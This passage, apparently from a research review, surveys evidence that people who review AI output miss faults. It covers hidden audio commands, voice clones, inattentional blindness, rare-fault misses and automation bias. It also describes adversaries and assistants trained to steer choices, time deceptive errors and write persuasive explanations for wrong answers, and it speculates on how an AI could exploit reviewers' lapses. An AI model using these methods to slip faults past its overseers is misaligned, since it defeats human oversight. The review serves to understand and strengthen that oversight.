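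Guan and Valiant also looked for new recordings like "Laurel". They used software to search 5,000 words for those with a similar balance of frequencies. They then filtered and slowed the best 50, listened to them and tested five on 15 people. The listeners disagreed about all five. For one clip, five people heard "worlds", four heard "yikes" or "yites" and six heard "nights" or "lights". The researchers doubt that this method would work for most words.

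### Sounds that only machines understand

A machine can also transcribe a command where people hear noise, music or nothing unusual. One way to make such a sound is to remove the features of speech that people need to understand it and keep those that the speech recognizer uses. Another is to add a hard-to-hear perturbation to ordinary speech or music.

Attackers can hide perturbations in audio by using masking, the tendency of a loud sound to make quieter ones inaudible. A loud tone sets part of the inner ear vibrating, so a fainter tone of similar frequency has little further effect. Masking also extends briefly before and after the loud sound. Software can calculate how loud an added sound may be at each frequency and moment before people should hear it, and an attacker can keep the perturbation below that limit. MP3 compression uses similar calculations to discard inaudible detail.

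Listeners often notice that something is wrong with altered audio. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), people reported noise in 6% of clean clips, 100% of clips altered without masking and 83% of clips altered with it. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82% of the original recordings as clean, but only 36% of those altered with masking. The listeners could still transcribe the original speech, and in most cases they heard none of the hidden words. A reviewer might therefore notice that a recording sounds bad without suspecting that it contains a hidden command.

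*Dompteur* (2021) presents a speech recognizer designed so that changes to the audio can fool it only if they fall within the range people can hear. Listening tests confirmed that people could hear the changes that succeeded.

Recent studies of language models that accept audio have also tested human listeners. In *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), 32 people tried to distinguish background sound from the same sound with a signal added near the upper limit of human hearing. The study found no evidence that they could do so reliably in any of five settings, including a quiet room and a street. The participants were aged 21 to 63, and high-frequency hearing declines with age, so a younger group might do better.

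In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), five people listened to 66 recordings of harmless phrases that had been altered to change an AI model's response. They identified the phrase correctly in all 330 judgments. The check suggested for altered photographs of damaged cars should therefore work here too, with a reviewer comparing what they hear to the model's report of the recording.

It also helps to distinguish noticing a sound from understanding it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) measured the two separately in a double-blind study that used other speech and background noise to cover an added voice. The paper points out that someone may notice the voice and still miss its malicious purpose.

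People can also misunderstand a recording because a machine has processed it first. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) added adversarial noise to recordings and tested them on software that removes background noise from speech. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers could understand most of the altered recordings and, on average, could not reliably tell them from the unaltered ones. But after the software cleaned the altered recordings, the speech was unintelligible. Someone who reviews only cleaned recordings may therefore need access to the uncleaned versions.

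### How much can people understand of these sounds?

An influential 2016 study reported that no listener could transcribe its hidden commands, even though speech software recognized them. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argued that transcription is too demanding a test, because people may understand part of a message without being able to write it down. They made new clips with the same method and recruited 100 people for each of five experiments in which listeners chose between two answers.

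| Task | Correct answers (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| Choose between a speech clip and the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same task, with the options hidden until the clip ended | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

The sums are the best evidence that people understood whole messages. Someone who heard only "minus" might guess that the smaller of the two answers was correct. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the trials where this strategy would give the wrong answer, and participants still got 67.8% of them right.

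These results do not mean that an unsuspecting bystander would understand a hidden command, because participants knew that the clips contained English or arithmetic and could replay them. For the missing-word tasks, Lepori and Firestone also chose the 20 phrases that people had most easily recognized as speech. Assuming that participants in the arithmetic test guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it only about 29% of the time.

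Even with a choice of answers, people sometimes fail to recognize the speech hidden in a sound. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), researchers told participants that the sound contained a voice and let them choose from several phrases. For five of the six clips, only one or two of 25 people picked the right phrase. Lepori and Firestone's commands began as speech and kept some of its structure, which may be why people could understand more of them.

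### Can small sound changes bias listeners?

No published experiment appears to have shown that small, optimized changes to a sound can push listeners toward an answer chosen in advance. Perturbations made with ordinary neural networks have had this effect on people viewing images. The closest test with sound is in *SirenAttack* (2019), where people heard spoken commands and chose from ten words. They recognized 93.5% of the unaltered recordings and 92.0% of those altered to make a machine identify a different word. They did not mistake any of the altered recordings for the word the machine identified.

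This is weak evidence that listeners are immune. Most participants recognized the original word easily, so a slight bias toward another word would not have changed their answers. A more sensitive test, modeled on the paired-picture experiments, could play two versions of an unclear syllable and ask listeners which sounds more like "ba" in one block of trials and which sounds more like "da" in the next.

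The choice of surrogate network would also matter. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether sounds that are equivalent to a network are also equivalent to people. They started with random noise and used gradient descent to make a network respond to it as it did to recorded speech. With s for the recording, x for the new sound and f for the network's activity at a chosen stage, the software solved:

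minimize over x the value of ‖f(x) − f(s)‖ / ‖f(s)‖

A model metamer is a different sound that produces nearly the same activity in the network as the original. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and picked the word in the middle from a list of 793. Metamers made from the later stages of the network sounded like noise, and people recognized far fewer words in them, although the network still recognized the words. Choosing from so many words was almost as demanding as transcription, so listeners may have understood more than their answers showed.

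Ordinary speech networks therefore seem to ignore differences that matter a great deal to people, which makes them doubtful surrogates for human listeners. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, especially when researchers perturbed a simulation of the inner ear's output instead of the raw sound. But many metamers from the networks' late stages remained unrecognizable, and greater robustness did not reliably make them clearer. Still, robust networks worked well as surrogates for images, so the obvious next test would be to use one to design speech perturbations.

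### Recognizing cloned voices

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of American voters received a call in which a synthetic version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and tested how convincing the clones were. When 304 listeners compared a real voice with its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two similar-sounding real people for the same person.

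Another 300 listeners judged one recording at a time. Unlike someone answering an unexpected phone call, they knew that some voices were synthetic. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), listeners called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human. When the test also included more obviously synthetic voices, the figures rose to 70% and 72%. Hearing those synthetic voices apparently made the clones seem more human.

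In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) reused these clones, and 172 listeners classified 54% of voices correctly. The listeners' confidence did not predict whether they were right, and people who were good at detecting synthetic faces were not reliably better with voices. Listeners who said they had paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, but this is hard to interpret because Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths from the recordings. The clones date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to detect.

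Training has not solved the problem so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards, the listeners' electrical brain activity differed between the two kinds of speech, but they were not significantly better at telling the two apart. They answered "AI" more often, perhaps because they had learned that two-thirds of the recordings were synthetic. A bank employee who reacted to training this way would stop more impostors but also turn away more genuine customers.

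## Failures of attention during review

A reviewer can miss a fault that nobody has disguised. People overlook things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, when faults are rare, or when an AI system has already suggested an answer. In one laboratory search task, the proportion of targets people missed was about four times as high when targets were rare as when they were common.

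### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to another task. In the best-known experiment, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players and stayed in view for 5 seconds. Of the 192 people in the analysis, 46% did not notice her.

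In half of the videos, the figures were transparent because the researchers had superimposed separate films. With solid figures, 33% of viewers still missed the woman. When viewers had to count bounced and thrown passes separately, the share who missed her rose from 36% to 55%. Of the viewers who followed the team in black, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those who followed the team in white. In another version, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and 6 of 12 viewers missed it.

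Experts also experience inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews a 2013 experiment in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. One set also contained a picture of a gorilla. Most of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, although most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

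Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, placed an image of a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because experts filter out details that don't help them match prints. The same filtering could make experts miss an unfamiliar kind of fault. For example, a lawyer who checks an AI-written contract for wrong dates and sums might not notice a missing clause.

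In 2010 Simons made a second video for viewers who knew about the gorilla in the first and expected another. He reports in *But Did You See the Gorilla* that they were so busy watching for it that they overlooked other unexpected events.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between one view and the next. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment in which people were giving directions to a stranger when two others carried a door between them and a different stranger took the first one's place. Many people kept talking without noticing. People also have great difficulty finding a change when an original and an altered picture alternate with a blank screen in between. In a 1975 experiment by Neisser and Becklen, 24 people followed one of two superimposed films. Women replaced all the players in one film for 20 seconds, and only three viewers mentioned it without prompting.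 The task divided viewers' attention, so the experiment combines change blindness with inattentional blindness.

People may look at a change without recognizing it as a fault. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, asked 59 people to judge whether photographs had been edited by AI. The edits replaced an object with one that either suited the scene or did not, so a dog might become a cat or a toaster. Webcams recorded roughly where participants looked.

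Participants recognized 841 of 1,704 edited pictures, or 49%. They looked at the edited area in 1,381 of these trials, and in at least 540 of those (39%) they still answered wrongly. They spent about 60% of the viewing time looking at large edits and about 16% looking at small ones. But recognition depended mainly on plausibility, and an implausible object roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. A reviewer may therefore look directly at a fault and accept it because it fits its surroundings.

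### Do people retain anything they did not notice?

In experiments on inattentional blindness, researchers usually ask people whether they noticed anything unusual. Some may answer "no" because they are unsure of what they saw. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) examined this possibility in five experiments with more than 25,000 people.

In the first experiment, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and participants judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared beside the cross. Afterwards, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of this group chose correctly. If each of them either knew the answer or guessed, about 27% of the group knew it.

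The researchers used signal detection theory to separate what people can perceive from how willing they are to report it. They compared H, the share who answered "yes" when an extra object was present, with F, the share who answered "yes" when there was none. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means greater sensitivity, and a positive c means reluctance to answer "yes". In the final experiment, an object crossed the screen for five seconds while participants counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges. About 71% of people who were shown the object reported it, and about 7% of those who were shown no extra object reported one. These rates give z values of 0.55 and −1.45, so d′ is 2.0 and c is 0.45.

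People who said they had missed the object could still report its colour and shape slightly better than chance, but not its location. With their d′ scores of 0.12 and 0.23, someone with no preference for either option would answer correctly about 52% and 55% of the time. A reviewer who reports no problems may therefore have registered something, but so faintly that it would seldom stop an approval.

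### When faults are rare

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

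Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 AI outputs, 100 of which (1%) are faulty. The reviewer would miss 7 faulty outputs at the miss rate for common targets (7%), but 30 at the rate for rare targets (30%). A company that had tested this reviewer on a sample in which half the outputs were faulty would therefore expect 7 misses and get 30. If the reviewer approved all the sound outputs, about 0.3% of the approved outputs would be faulty, instead of the expected 0.07%.

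Some types of fault can also be much rarer than the overall share of faulty outputs suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 10 of the 100 faults in the example belonged to a type this rare, a reviewer who performed like the players would miss about 7 of them.

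People sometimes notice a rare target but answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them reverse their previous answer by pressing a key.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. They doubted that habit would explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence there.

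Later evidence suggests that radiologists are affected after all. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, describes an experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays). Over nine months, the team slipped selected cases into a hospital's normal workload at one or two a week, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When a group of radiologists read all of these cases in a single session, where cancers were common, they missed 12%. The normal rate in North America is only three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

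Two other changes in behaviour contribute to the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner when they find nothing (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). They therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn, although planted test cases are one possible remedy.

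The effect can also persist when several people judge the same item. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people labelling images to train AI systems. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but the combined labels still had more misses when targets were rarer. In one condition where 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their judgments did not help. When individuals miss a target more than half the time, a majority vote makes misses more common. If three people each independently miss a target 55% of the time, at least two of them will miss it 57% of the time.

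### Wandering minds and searches that end too early

Vigilance decline is a drop in detection over a period of watching. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A reviewer reading an AI system's report can likewise look again, but only if they are paying attention.

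Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied lapses in a task of this kind. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

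People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. For displays that contained a target, the best-fitting statistical model included mind wandering but no effect of prevalence. Models without mind wandering fitted more than a thousand times worse.

Dewis and colleagues recorded mind wandering but did not cause it, so something else, such as fatigue, might have produced both the wandering and the misses. They also compared focused and unfocused moments rather than the beginning and end of the session, so they did not measure vigilance decline itself, though their results suggest a cause of it.

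Finding one fault can make a reviewer more likely to miss another. Researchers call these errors subsequent search misses, or by an older name, "satisfaction of search", from the idea that a successful searcher stops looking. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that radiologists who notice one abnormality may be less likely to notice others in the same image. Similarly, a programmer who finds a spelling mistake in AI-written code might fix it, feel that the review has succeeded and miss a security flaw a few lines below.

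Reviewers may also have more to check than they can handle. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who has to review an AI system's explanations of possible cyberattacks. It cites a 2023 industry report that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and cannot deal with 67% of them. The teams say 83% of the alerts are false. People who receive so many false alerts learn to ignore alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

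Conklin and colleagues expect reviewers to perform worst when the submarine is busiest, such as when many other ships are nearby. They propose estimating the technician's workload from the submarine's own data and showing fewer minor alerts at busy times. They have not tested whether such data predict how well people review, but the basic idea fits the basketball experiment, in which people missed more when the counting task was harder.

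### When an AI system has already suggested an answer

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

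| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) compared people who classified samples of dark and light cells alone with people who received suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI gave wrong advice only on samples with 60% dark cells. On these samples, participants with the AI erred 32 to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for those working alone. On samples with 40% dark cells, where the advice was correct, the AI cut the error rate from 13% to between 3 and 5%.

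The AI's mistake also influenced later judgments. In the second phase of the experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the samples with 60% dark cells. The error rate was 15% for those who had been warned about errors and 6% for those who had never used the AI. The warning reduced this after-effect but made little difference while people were receiving the wrong advice (32% errors with a warning and 35% without).

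Wrong advice did less damage in a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025). Correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points. For students, the loss was 9.6 points. If these effects held in practice, the feedback would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 26% of the time:

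13.4 · p = 4.8 · (1 − p), so p = 4.8 / 18.2 ≈ 0.26

This calculation offers little reassurance if someone can choose which cases the reviewer sees. An attacker could select only cases that the AI gets wrong, and the feedback would then lower accuracy on average.

Reviewers of text also let many errors through. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted, and missed omissions about as often as false statements. This result does not show how many misses came from trusting the AI rather than from ordinary inattention.

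AI systems often mark suspicious areas on an image, which could draw attention away from faults they have not marked. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) compared how accurately three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn by software. When the software had found the abnormalities, the boxes improved all three readers' accuracy. When it had missed something, one reader's accuracy fell from 66.7% without boxes to 16.7% with them, while the other two improved from 58.3% to 66.7% and from 41.7% to 58.3%. These percentages come from only about a dozen X-rays per reader, so the experiment cannot show whether the first reader's drop is typical.

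Other research offers reasons to expect some harm. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, report that people reading mammograms make more misses and false alarms when the detection software is wrong. Patterson and Kunar tested a written message beside the image instead of marks on it, because marks capture attention and can cover tissue that the reader needs to see. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) discusses another possible mechanism, in which an incorrect mark leads people to stop searching before they reach an unmarked fault.

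### Could an AI system exploit these lapses?

The experiments show that attention fails systematically under certain conditions, such as when faults are rare or unexpected, but not that people always miss the same faults. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people searching for a T among Ls miss 5 to 10% of clearly visible targets. It describes an earlier study that found these misses were largely random, and someone who missed a T was hardly more likely than usual to miss it when the same display appeared again.

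People who miss a target are more likely to miss it again if it is hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. When both targets in a display were easy to see, people made errors both times on 4.8% of displays, about the rate expected by chance. When one target was easy to see and the other hard, the figure was 17.8%. Most of the excess came from missing the same target twice, especially the hard one. A second look or a second reader should therefore help more with conspicuous faults than with faint ones.

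An optimized system could place faults where attention is weakest, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result. Such a system would need to predict where people look, and Deng has built a model that does this for edited pictures. Given a picture and the location of the edit, the model generates a likely path for a viewer's eyes. On new pictures, its predictions of how much people would explore the edited area correlated at 0.77 to 0.82 with their actual behaviour. Much of this correlation came from separating large edits from small ones. Among edits of similar size and plausibility, it was only 0.44 to 0.63.

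The model was less successful at predicting how often people would look at an edit and still fail to recognize it. Its predictions correlated with the observed rate at 0.55, compared with 0.48 for a simple formula using only the edit's size and plausibility. Even so, software that could test thousands of versions of an edit might use an imperfect predictor to choose a small, plausible change in an area that people are unlikely to examine.

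*Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (2017) trained a network to alter photographs to direct people's gaze. It used DeepGaze, a model of where people look, as a surrogate for human attention, and trained the network to make changes that led DeepGaze to predict a chosen pattern of attention. The researchers made two altered versions of each of 24 photographs, meant to change viewers' behaviour in opposite directions, usually by making particular objects more or less conspicuous, and measured where people looked. Altering an image took about a tenth of a second, fast enough to adjust a picture interactively.

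*GazeFusion* (2024) applies the idea to newly generated images. The user provides a map of which regions should attract attention, and the generator produces a picture that matches both the map and a text prompt. The researchers tested the results by tracking people's eyes as they viewed a series of generated pictures.

Both projects measured where people looked, but not whether they missed a fault elsewhere in the picture. The gorilla experiments show that people can look at something without noticing it, so a change in gaze alone would not prove that reviewers had become easier to mislead. A direct test would put the same fault in two versions of a picture, one designed to draw the eye towards the fault and one designed to draw the eye away from it, and compare how often reviewers approved each version.

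An attacker might also distract a reviewer without altering the faulty output. Conklin and colleagues leave the number of non-cyber alerts out of their rules for estimating the technician's workload, noting that an attacker might influence it. Someone could trigger hundreds of harmless alerts to keep the technician busy during the real intrusion. An attacker might more easily exploit subsequent search misses by including an obvious but trivial mistake for the reviewer to find first.

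## Systems trained to steer human choices and trust

Researchers have trained programs to influence what people choose and how much they trust an AI assistant. These programs can monitor a person's responses and adapt to them, whereas an attacker who plants a distraction has to guess how the reviewer will react. In one experiment, people chose the program's target option 70% of the time, although both options carried the same number of rewards and nothing on the screen was hard to see.

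### Training an adversary on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built programs, which they call adversaries, that control what a participant sees or earns in a simple task. Training an adversary directly on volunteers would have taken far too long, so they used a model of human behaviour instead, much as image attacks use a surrogate network.

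They began with records of people doing the task without an adversary and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. This kind of network keeps a running summary of past choices and outcomes and uses it to predict the next choice. Write aₜⁿ for the action that person n took on trial t, πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) for the probability the network gave to that action, and Θ for the network's parameters. The fitting minimized:

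L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Dezfouli and colleagues report that each network had only 3 to 10 units. Small networks are less likely to make wild predictions about situations that nobody in the records had faced.

The researchers then froze this model and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring a reward. The adversary received a reward whenever the simulated person behaved as the researchers wanted. For the first task, they tried training runs of up to 900,000 steps.

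Finally, the researchers ran the adversary on new volunteers. In two of the three tasks, the recurrent network tracked each volunteer's choices and passed its summary of them to the adversary, which selected what happened next.

### Biased choices, extra errors and misplaced investments

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiling face meant they had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether either side would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the session. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) was the source of the task and launched a competition between psychological principles and mathematical models for influencing choice. Dezfouli and colleagues trained on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the side it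 was steering them toward 70% of the time. Simulated people had chosen that side 76.4% of the time.

The rule fixed how many rewards each side received, but not how many of those rewards people found. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target side until the simulated person settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other side on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that side. Someone who picks the target on 90% of trials at these times will find only about 2 of every 20 rewards placed on the other side. When the person did choose the other side, the adversary briefly rewarded the target side more often.

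These tactics depended on a good model of the person. The researchers trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This adversary drew Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time, but it drew the model of human players there only 58.1% of the time. The adversary designed for people drew Q-learning to the target 55.2% of the time.

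A hand-written rule can work as well as a learned adversary. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a rule entered in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. The rule gave rewards on the target side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals. If the participant tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they came back. The 262 people who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6, about as many as random choice would yield.

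Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their rule beat every other entry, but *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that mathematical models worked best. The competition had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for rules that respond to the participant, which may explain the disagreement.

Dezfouli and colleagues' second task measured how well people can hold back a habitual response. Participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common symbol and did nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and did not see the participant's responses. After training on a model of 770 people, it led 139 new participants to make an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were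 more error-prone, but spaced them out enough that people did not become alert to them. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so inattentive participants do not explain the result.

This task is the most like routine approval. If the same effect occurs in review, software that controls the order of a reviewer's cases could cause extra mistakes without altering the cases themselves.

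The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and sent some of them, x, to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee returned a share r of it. The adversary played the trustee. The researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. In a single round, equal earnings require:

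20 − x + 3xr = 3x(1 − r), so r = 2/3 − 10/(3x)

To make the earnings equal, the trustee should return a third of the tripled sum to an investor who sends 10 units. If the investor sends fewer than 5, no repayment can make the earnings equal, so even the fair trustee first has to encourage larger investments.

Playing against 209 people, the profit-seeking trustee earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. The fair trustee, tested on 155 others, left a smaller gap between its own earnings and the investor's than either the random or the profit-seeking trustee did. Both trained trustees could start by repaying generously to build trust, but the profit-seeking one then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Investors could therefore infer little about later repayments from generous early ones.

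### An assistant that chooses when to be wrong

An AI assistant that gives bad advice too often loses its influence. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) argues that attacks on AI systems with human users are therefore self-limiting, and that the timing of errors can matter more than their number. The evidence for the second claim comes from simulations, not from people. The paper also reports a search of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples that found only nine dealing meaningfully with human factors, although the automated filters may have missed some.

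*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a strategically timed attack on 25 teams of three students. The teams played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly, and the players then learned the correct answer.

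For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it used a model of the players' trust to decide when a wrong answer would do the most damage. One version of this model came from psychology. With nₛ and n_f for the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and wₛ and w_f for how strongly people react to each, the average trust it predicts, before adjusting for the other team members, is:

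(1 + wₛnₛ) / (2 + wₛnₛ + w_fn_f)

For example, suppose wₛ is 1 and w_f is 3. An assistant that has been right eight times and wrong twice has a predicted trust of 9/16, or 0.56. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/19, or 0.47. The assistant therefore had to weigh the immediate damage from a wrong answer against the loss of future influence. The other version replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on earlier games and planned five rounds ahead.

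When the assistant gave a wrong answer, it agreed with the team's most accurate player so far if that player was also wrong, so the bad advice had that player's support.

The 13 teams facing the neural-network version scored significantly worse than teams had without an attack (p < 0.01). The drop was not significant for the 12 teams facing the psychological version (p = 0.12). Some of the loss was automatic, because any points the players gave the assistant were worthless when it was wrong. The experiment did not include an assistant that made equally many mistakes at random, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from the timing of the mistakes.

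Some players deferred to the assistant even in the opening rounds. In one chat, a player who had no idea which English county was correct leaned towards Hertfordshire only because the AI had chosen it, which is a simple case of automation bias. The teams gave the neural-network version fewer points as its errors accumulated, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The teams also failed to learn which of their own members was the most reliable.

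### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An AI system can also influence a reviewer through the reasons it gives. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. A language model had been told to write explanations that would persuade readers the given answer was correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

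The researchers measured the effect with a trust miscalibration gap. For question q and explanation style s:

ΔT(q, s) = average trust when the answer is wrong − average trust when it is right

A careful reader should produce a strongly negative gap. A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones.

Across all trials, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones. In the roughly 65% of trials where they said they had relied on the explanation, average trust was almost equal, at 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. These averages make participants look more gullible than they were, because someone who knew an answer was wrong would probably cite their own knowledge instead. When participants did cite their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

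The subject of the question made a large difference:

| Subject | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | −1.29 |

Trust also depended on how hard the question was. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more (by 0.20 points). The explanations were therefore most misleading on hard questions, where readers were least able to check them.

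The most effective style, with a gap of +0.91, combined step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual formatting. Flattery and expressions of empathy generally earned less trust than a neutral tone.

The exact ranking of styles is unreliable because each of the 126 possible combinations had, on average, only about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of right ones. All ten of the least effective combinations used equations or proofs, which appeared only with mathematics and logic questions, where people were better at spotting wrong answers anyway. The advantage of citations and statistics is more convincing because it held in nearly every subject.

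Younger and less educated participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap was only −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24, compared with −0.60 for those aged 45 to 54. It was −0.19 for people without a bachelor's degree and −0.56 for those whose highest degree was a bachelor's.

Fan and colleagues also count people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, because they rated their trust in wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61. But they rated their trust in right answers at 5.78, so their gap of −1.17 was better than average. Their high ratings would be dangerous if these people approved every answer they trusted above a fixed level, but less so if they were choosing between two answers.

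The study measured stated trust, not decisions. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, a far higher share than most reviewers would encounter. The overall gap in trust is between right and wrong answers explained in the same range of styles, so it measures how poorly people told them apart, but not how much the persuasive writing contributed.

### Pictures edited to win a choice

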